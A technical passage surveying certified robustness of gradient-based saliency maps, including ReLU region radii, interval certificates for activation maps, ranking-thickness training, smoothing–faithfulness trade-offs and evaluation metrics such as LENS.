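For a ReLU network, the distance to the nearest crease gives an exact guarantee. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute it from the inputs to the hidden units. Each unit switches on or off where its input z crosses zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear and every z is a linear function of the image. The distance to the switching point of one unit is |z|/‖∇z‖₂, and the certified radius is the smallest such distance over all units:

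ρ = min |z| / ‖∇z‖₂.

In the three-input example, the only switch is at u − v = 0. At x, u − v is 0.02 and its gradient is (2, −3, 0), which gives the earlier radius of 0.02/√13, or about 0.0055.

Within that radius, the cosine similarity is 1 and the top K set does not change. The guarantee needs no sampling, but a single unit close to switching can make the radius tiny, even if that unit barely affects the map. Large networks have many more units that could shrink the radius this way.

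Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. Their penalty discourages steep unit inputs and values of z close to zero. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, they report:

| Training | Accuracy | Median ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.435 |

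If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the median radius for ordinary training allows a single pixel to change by 0.15/255. The strongest penalty raises the median radius almost to the 0.03 that Levine and colleagues used on ImageNet, but for digit images with 784 pixels. Some regions became large enough to contain several test images. In the 97% network, similar-looking digits such as 1 and 7 could share a region and therefore have the same gradient.

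Computing the radius requires the gradient of every unit. Lee and colleagues obtain these gradients from one forward pass per input value plus one more, and the passes can run in parallel. A 299 × 299 colour photograph has about 268,000 values, and they judged the exact calculation too demanding for such images without a cluster of graphics cards.

They could still train a ResNet-18 at that size by estimating the penalty from a random sample of input values. To test it, they searched for the largest change in the gradient near each image. The median fell from 1,118 to 1,047, about 6%, with no loss of accuracy. This measured improvement has no certificate and is much smaller than the one on MNIST.

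### Intervals for activation maps and gradients

A certificate can let units switch if it accounts for how much each one can change. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) does this for class activation maps (CAM), the weighted sums of feature maps that Anani and colleagues also tested. Its method, CORGI, limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation.

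CORGI uses an existing tool, CNN-Cert, to compute a lower and an upper limit for every activation in the last convolutional layer. It then finds the lowest possible map score at a location by multiplying positive weights by lower limits and negative weights by upper limits. It swaps the limits to find the highest possible score.

Suppose that two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. At location A, the first activation lies between 1.0 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, so the score lies between 1.5 and 2.1. At location B, the activations lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and between 0.1 and 0.2, so the score lies between 0.8 and 1.3. A therefore scores higher than B for every perturbation within the limit. If the smallest lower bound among the top K locations is at least as large as the largest upper bound among the rest, no location outside the top K can overtake one inside it.

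Repeating the test at different radii finds the largest one that passes. The search as printed moves the wrong end of its interval and would always return 1. The reported radii are far smaller, so this is presumably a misprint. A relaxed version of the test certifies that the original top K stay within a larger top group, which helps when two scores near the cutoff are almost equal.

Gu and colleagues tested a network with four convolutional layers (8, 8, 16 and 16 filters) on 48 × 48 photographs of German traffic signs. For one "no entry" sign, the top 15 locations were safe up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0009, about a quarter of a colour level. An attack limited to 0.002 displaced one of the 15, and an attack limited to 0.07 displaced 12. On average, the certified radius was four to five times smaller than the perturbation the attack needed.

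A change of 0.0009 in all 6,912 colour values has an ℓ2 length of 0.075. To cover the same perturbations, an ℓ2 certificate would need that radius, which is more than twice the 0.03 in the ImageNet tests. CORGI therefore gives a respectable guarantee for this image, and the guarantee applies to the map without any noise. But the network is tiny, and intervals usually widen from layer to layer because the calculation combines extreme values that may never occur together. The guarantee does not cover the label, although the radii for labels were almost always larger than those for maps.

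*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to gradients. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the input gradient over a whole region, then finds the explanation within those limits that differs most from the original. If that explanation's mean squared error is below a chosen tolerance, no attack in the region can exceed the tolerance. For example, suppose a gradient of (1, 0) can range from 0.8 to 1.1 in its first entry and from −0.3 to 0.1 in its second. The largest possible errors are 0.2 and 0.3, so the mean squared error is at most 0.065.

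The region can also consist of small changes to the network's weights, which none of the smoothing certificates cover. The method can enforce these limits during training, which makes the network closer to linear around each input. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the most extreme setting produced a classifier that was linear everywhere. Such a classifier has perfectly stable gradients but can't separate classes that need a curved boundary.

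### Training for wider rank gaps

Limits on every entry are more than a user needs if only the order of the top features matters. Two gradient entries g_i and g_j trade places only if a perturbation closes the gap between them. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gap by (H_i − H_j)·δ, where H_i and H_j are the rows of the second-derivative matrix for the two features. The order then holds up to a radius of

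(g_i − g_j) / ‖H_i − H_j‖₂.

With a gap of 0.10 and rows that differ by a vector of length 2, the radius is 0.05. If the two rows are equal, both entries change by the same amount, so the gap does not close, however sensitive each entry is. This calculation is a certificate only if the limit on the rows holds throughout the ball, not just at x.

Training can widen the gaps or bring the rows closer together. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines ranking thickness, which measures how firmly the features keep their order when the input changes. Computing it directly requires sampling many neighbours of each input, so the paper's method, R2ET, instead adds easily computed bounds on the thickness to the training loss. R2ET does not need to run an attack during training, unlike the defence that Levine and colleagues tested on MNIST.

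The extended version, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), compares R2ET and three variants with seven other methods on seven datasets of tables, images and graphs, using two network architectures. Thickness was a strong indicator of whether the top features stayed in place. According to the 2022 paper, however, R2ET does not always produce the network with the thickest ranking or consistently beat the alternatives, because it optimizes bounds on the thickness rather than the thickness itself.

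## What certified stability costs in explanation quality

A map that gives the same scores to every image explains nothing, yet it passes every stability test described so far. Its top-K overlap is 100% at any radius, and no pixel changes class. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out that a constant explanation trivially minimizes sensitivity, their measure of how much an explanation changes near an input.

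A user can approach this extreme gradually by replacing a map g(x) with (1 − λ)g(x) + λc, where c is a fixed image, and increasing λ. At λ = 0.9, every perturbation moves the map a tenth as far, so any distance bound becomes ten times tighter, although the map contains no new information about the network.

Very heavy noise has a similar effect. The central lemma limits how much the averages can differ between any two inputs, including two unrelated photographs. If two photographs differ by 0.3 in each of their 150,528 values, the Euclidean distance between them is about 116. At σ = 1,160, their averages could differ by at most 0.04, so their maps would be nearly identical. Nobody uses that much noise, but smaller amounts can also remove information.

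### What each setting gives up

A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of F, the average of the class score over noisy copies of the image. The map describes F perfectly, but F is not the network that classified the image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) calls a function like F a surrogate. According to the paper, gradient maps of ReLU networks look grainy because the networks rely on high-frequency information, meaning score changes over very short distances. SmoothGrad's surrogate lacks much of this information, so its maps are simpler but less faithful to the network.

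Averaging removes more detail from the gradient as σ grows. If the score contains a ripple that repeats every P units along some direction in the space of images, averaging multiplies the ripple's contribution to the gradient by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). For P = 0.5, 82% of the contribution survives at σ = 0.05, but only 4% at σ = 0.2. If the prediction depends on that ripple, the smoothed map at σ = 0.2 leaves out almost all of that evidence. How much is lost depends on the network, since averaging doesn't change the gradient of a linear or quadratic score at any σ.

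Thresholding discards the size of each derivative. In the earlier table of five colour values, A and B had average gradient magnitudes of 87.5 and 5.25, but both scored 1.00 after sparsification. Thresholding also discards the sign, so a feature whose large derivatives cancel to 0 in SmoothGrad can get the highest score in Sparsified SmoothGrad. The 0 is correct for F, because a small change to that feature leaves the averaged score unchanged.

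A larger kept fraction τ or a larger K makes the map coarser. A pixel certified for the top 5% of a 224 × 224 map is one of about 2,500, while a pixel certified for the top half is one of about 25,000. Raising K also makes overlap easier to achieve. Two unrelated maps share about 20% of their top features when K is a fifth of n, and 50% when K is half. If K is three quarters of n, any two maps must share at least two thirds of their top features, because only a quarter of the features lie outside each map's top K.

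### Theories of the trade-off

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that composing a non-robust network with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. A kernel here is a weighting function for averaging over nearby inputs, such as the Gaussian density in SmoothGrad. They also argue that, for any model, an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory. Smoothing does not always reduce faithfulness, since a linear network has the same gradient everywhere and its explanations are unchanged.

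Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how stable the map is when the training data change, rather than the input. Their stability error compares networks trained on two datasets that differ in a single example, and takes the worst case over datasets and inputs. They stress that a low error does not imply robustness to attacks, but the same σ controls both kinds of stability.

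The proof uses the earlier formula, which computes SmoothGrad from scores alone as the average of f(x + ε) · ε/σ². Therefore, if retraining changes every class score by at most D, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most D/σ. A plain gradient has no such limit, because even a tiny ripple in the score can have a steep slope.

For training by stochastic gradient descent with a step size of at most c/t at step t, Ye and Farnia first bound the stability error of the plain gradient. The bound shrinks as the number of training examples grows and increases with the number of steps. For SmoothGrad they multiply it by a factor that depends on the network's weights. If each of the k weight matrices has a norm limit of 1, the factor simplifies to

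(1 / ((k − 1)σ))^(1/(βc + 1)),

where β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change. For 50 layers, σ = 0.2 and βc = 1, the factor is about 0.32. The paper's introduction describes an improvement by 1/σ, but that rate holds only if βc is close to zero. With βc = 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by only about 29%. The factor is also below 1 only when σ exceeds 1/(k − 1), so a two-layer network of this kind would need noise as large as the range from black to white.

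For the cost, they define the fidelity error as the expected distance between the smoothed map and the original one, again in the worst case, and prove that it is at most

Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the weights. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that the error must grow with σ. It is also very loose for photographs. With norm limits of 1, no gradient is longer than 1, so two maps can never be more than 2 apart. At σ = 0.2 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the bound for a two-layer network is about 78.

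The proof also assumes that the slope of the activation function changes gradually, which excludes ReLU. Right next to the crease in the three-input example, the gradient is (3, 1, −2), but even very light noise gives a smoothed map close to (2, 2.5, −2). The distance between them is 1.8 however small σ is, whereas the bound goes to zero as σ does.

The experiments give better evidence that stability reduces explanation quality. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet training data. As σ increased, the two networks' maps moved closer together, and each map moved further from its own network's unsmoothed gradient. The maps may have moved closer together partly because heavy smoothing reduces their norms, and two maps with small norms cannot be far apart.

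A comparison of top pixels avoids that problem. For 512 ImageNet photographs, Ye and Farnia divided the number of pixels in both networks' top 500 by the number in either. They used 100 noisy copies and a σ of 15% of the pixel range:

| Difference between the two networks | Map | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images | Integrated gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 |
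| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Gradient | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T) | Gradient | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the agreement in most of these comparisons. Even so, a score of 0.122 means the two networks shared only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ to suit the task. Someone investigating why one network misclassified an image needs that network's actual gradient, while someone looking for general patterns in medical images may prefer features that persist after retraining.

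### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Fidelity in this sense compares a smoothed map with a gradient map, but the gradient is only one description of the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) groups measures of faithfulness by whether they penalize an explanation for missing important features, for highlighting unimportant ones, or for both. These measures can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models.

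Yeh and colleagues use a proxy called infidelity. It treats the map as a prediction of how the score will respond to a perturbation, and averages the squared error over random perturbations. For a map φ and Gaussian perturbations ε, this is

E[(φ·ε − (S(x + ε) − S(x)))²].

"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" shows that modest smoothing can lower both the sensitivity and the infidelity of an explanation, which seems to contradict the trade-off between stability and fidelity.

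The scale of the test perturbations explains much of the disagreement. Setting the derivative of the infidelity with respect to φ to zero gives φ = E[ε · S(x + ε)]/σ², which is the SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad is therefore the best linear description of how the score responds to Gaussian perturbations with the same σ. The plain gradient describes the response better when the perturbations are much smaller.

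In the three-input example, the root-mean-square errors are:

| Standard deviation of the test perturbations | Error of the plain gradient | Error of SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The two maps are equally accurate at a standard deviation of about 0.008. At smaller standard deviations, most perturbations stay on one side of the crease, where the gradient is exact, but at larger ones many cross to the other side, where the gradient does not describe the network's response. A user who wants to know how the network responds to realistic changes might therefore prefer the smoothed map, even though it is further from the gradient. This argument supports SmoothGrad with its signs and magnitudes intact, but not the sparsified map, which no longer predicts a change in the score.

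Hanxiao Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, also found that SmoothGrad can significantly improve how well explanations generalize. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, partly because some insights should hold across different methods. The constant map is robust without responding to the network, so robustness alone does not make an explanation faithful. The argument is more convincing for methods that do respond to the network, where instability is a reason to doubt a result.

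### Locating objects

Localization tests check whether a map highlights the object the network recognized. Liu and colleagues used a top-K version of the pointing game, which measures how well a map's highest-scoring pixels match the region people marked as the object. Rényi-Robust-Smooth, their method of averaging gradual rank scores, did better than Sparsified SmoothGrad, and they concluded that its extra robustness did not reduce accuracy.

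This result compares two smoothed methods, so it does not measure how much explanation quality drops when a plain gradient is smoothed. Objects in photographs can also be large, and if the marked region fills 40% of the image, randomly chosen pixels fall inside it 40% of the time. A faithful map would fail the test if the network recognized a boat by the water around it.

Anani and colleagues made the correct region easier to define by combining four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid of 448 × 448 pixels and asking for an explanation of one class. Their certified score is the share of pixels certified as "in" that fall within the correct photograph. Random placement would score 25%.

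The plain gradient's stability and localization can differ widely. At the input of ResNet-18 with a radius of 0.10, it had the highest localization score of the gradient-based methods, although almost none of its pixels could be certified. At the last layer, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation had very high certification rates but located the correct photograph no better than chance. As explained earlier, their maps at that layer are nearly constant.

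The example grids at the last layer show every pixel certified as "out". The score for such a grid is zero divided by zero, so the chance-level average must come from other grids or from a convention for scoring empty maps.

LRP, RISE and Occlusion came close to perfect localization at the input when τ was 10%. A smaller τ makes this easier because the correct photograph covers a quarter of the grid. All of the top pixels can lie inside it when τ is 10%, but at most half can when τ is 50% and every top pixel is certified.

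Certification can also improve localization by removing unreliable pixels. At the input, gradient-based and CAM methods scored higher on the certified test than on the ordinary one, and raising the agreement threshold t from 0.60 to 0.75 helped most methods. But the score doesn't depend on how many pixels remain. A map with only ten certified pixels, all in the correct photograph, scores 100%, though it is probably less useful than a map with 10,000 certified pixels, 9,000 of them in the correct photograph, which scores 90%.

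A perturbation can turn certified pixels grey, so the proof does not establish Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified score stays the same throughout the radius. If 80 of 100 certified pixels lie in the correct photograph and 40 of those 80 turn grey, the score falls from 80% to 67%.

### Deleting pixels

A deletion test measures faithfulness without needing marked objects. Anani and colleagues set the pixels certified as "in" to zero, starting with those in the smallest top group, and recorded the network's confidence in the original class after each step. If the pixels are important, confidence should fall quickly. At the input of ResNet-18, LRP and RISE produced the steepest initial drop and Grad-CAM the smallest. At the last layer, the predicted class changed after one step for most methods.

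The gradient and Guided Backpropagation also caused steep drops at the last layer, even though they localized only at chance level. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting pixels in these maps' grid-like patterns disrupts the network even though the patterns don't identify anything relevant.

Deletion can do this because a deleted pixel is set to zero, which is still a colour. This adds black dots and sharp edges that the network may not have been trained on. The first layer of ResNet-18 uses filters that cover 7 × 7 pixels. Deleting one pixel from every 7 × 7 block removes 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels but places a black dot within every filter position. Deleting one 32 × 32 square removes the same number of pixels but affects only about 3% of the positions. The regular dots could therefore lower confidence more than the square, even if neither pattern covers the object.

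The test also mixes faithfulness with the number of pixels a method certifies. A method that abstains on nearly every pixel has almost nothing to delete, so its confidence curve stays flat even if its original map was accurate, while a method with many certified pixels deletes more of the image at each step. Deleting the same number of pixels for every method, and comparing the result with deleting the same pattern at random positions, would separate these effects better.

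Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar images by retraining the network after removing pixels. In their benchmark, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels, but squared SmoothGrad did better. Squaring discards the gradients' signs, so losing them does not necessarily make a ranking worse. Levine and colleagues obtained vacuous certificates for a scaled form of squared SmoothGrad, so a poor certificate need not mean a poor explanation.

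### Harmless shifts and top-K overlap

Certificates may also guarantee the wrong kind of similarity. Suppose a map highlights a vertical line 100 pixels long, and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the right. The top-100 overlap falls from 100% to zero, but a person would hardly notice the difference.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-K overlap exaggerates fragility for this reason. Their locality-sensitive measures, called LENS, count a top pixel as preserved if it has a match nearby. Let A and B be the sets of top K pixels before and after the perturbation, and let N_w(A) contain every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in A. The two main measures are

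LENS-precision = |A ∩ N_w(B)| / K and LENS-recall = |B ∩ N_w(A)| / K.

With w = 1, both are 100% for the shifted line. Kamath and colleagues also propose picking "diverse" top pixels by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring remaining pixel and excluding its neighbours, so that the selection covers more than one part of the image. For one attacked flower photograph, the ordinary overlap was 14%, LENS-recall with w = 2 was 40%, and the same measure on diverse pixels was 95%.

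Some of this increase comes from the measure itself. If 1,000 top pixels are scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image, their 7 × 7 neighbourhoods cover about 62% of it. Two unrelated random maps would therefore score about 62% with w = 3, compared with 2% for ordinary overlap. On MNIST, Kamath and colleagues report LENS-precision above 90% under attack, against an ordinary overlap near 40%. With their settings (K = 100 and w = 1), random maps would score about 68% on LENS-precision and 13% on ordinary overlap. Real maps are more clustered, which changes these baselines, but a high LENS score is still weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

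They also asked people to compare pairs of maps for flower photographs, and reported that 70% of the results agreed with LENS and 30% with top-K overlap. The categories favour LENS, because an answer counted for it if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-K overlap.

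An existing certificate for top-K overlap also gives a lower bound on LENS-precision and LENS-recall, because every pixel lies in its own neighbourhood. The bound does not count near misses, and it does not apply to diverse pixels, which are selected by location as well as rank.

Kamath and colleagues also blur the map by averaging it over small windows, and prove that this never increases the ℓ2 distance between two maps. The distance bounds for signed SmoothGrad therefore hold for the blurred map too. If a user blurs the map of each noisy copy before averaging the maps, the scores stay between 0 and 1, so the top-K certificate guarantees the overlap between blurred maps.

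They also measure Kendall's rank correlation on the blurred map, which is 1 if all pairs of pixels keep their order and −1 if all pairs reverse. If the pairwise theorem certifies that a share s of the pairs keep their order, the correlation is at least 2s − 1, ignoring ties. In the earlier example with eight features and σ = 0.2, the theorem certifies 23 of the 28 pairs at a radius of 0.06, so the correlation is at least 0.64.

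### Stable maps from robust networks

If the network's own maps were stable, a user could skip smoothing and avoid the loss in explanation quality. Tan and Tian prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, and conclude that robust models provide robust explanations "for free". That conclusion depends largely on what counts as a robust model, because stable scores do not guarantee stable gradients. In the three-input example, a small perturbation changes the score by about 2% but completely reorders the gradient.

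The evidence from networks trained to resist attacks on their labels is mixed. Kamath and colleagues found that this training made maps more robust on small datasets, but that the advantage disappeared on ImageNet. They measured the top-K overlap for ResNet-50 after randomly raising or lowering every pixel value:

| Map | Ordinary training | Training against label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 17% |
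| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% |

The training helped DeepLIFT but made both kinds of gradient map less stable. Tiejin Chen describes a study of many models trained to different degrees of robustness to label attacks. The study found that label robustness comes from a loss that is nearly flat around each input, but this flatness is not the main source of robust explanations.

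Training that targets the maps directly is more promising. *Robust Ranking Explanations* reports that R2ET, which trains networks to keep their top features in order, makes explanations more robust while retaining classification accuracy. However, a network can classify just as well while using different features. Its stable map may then faithfully explain the new network, but it does not explain the original network's predictions.
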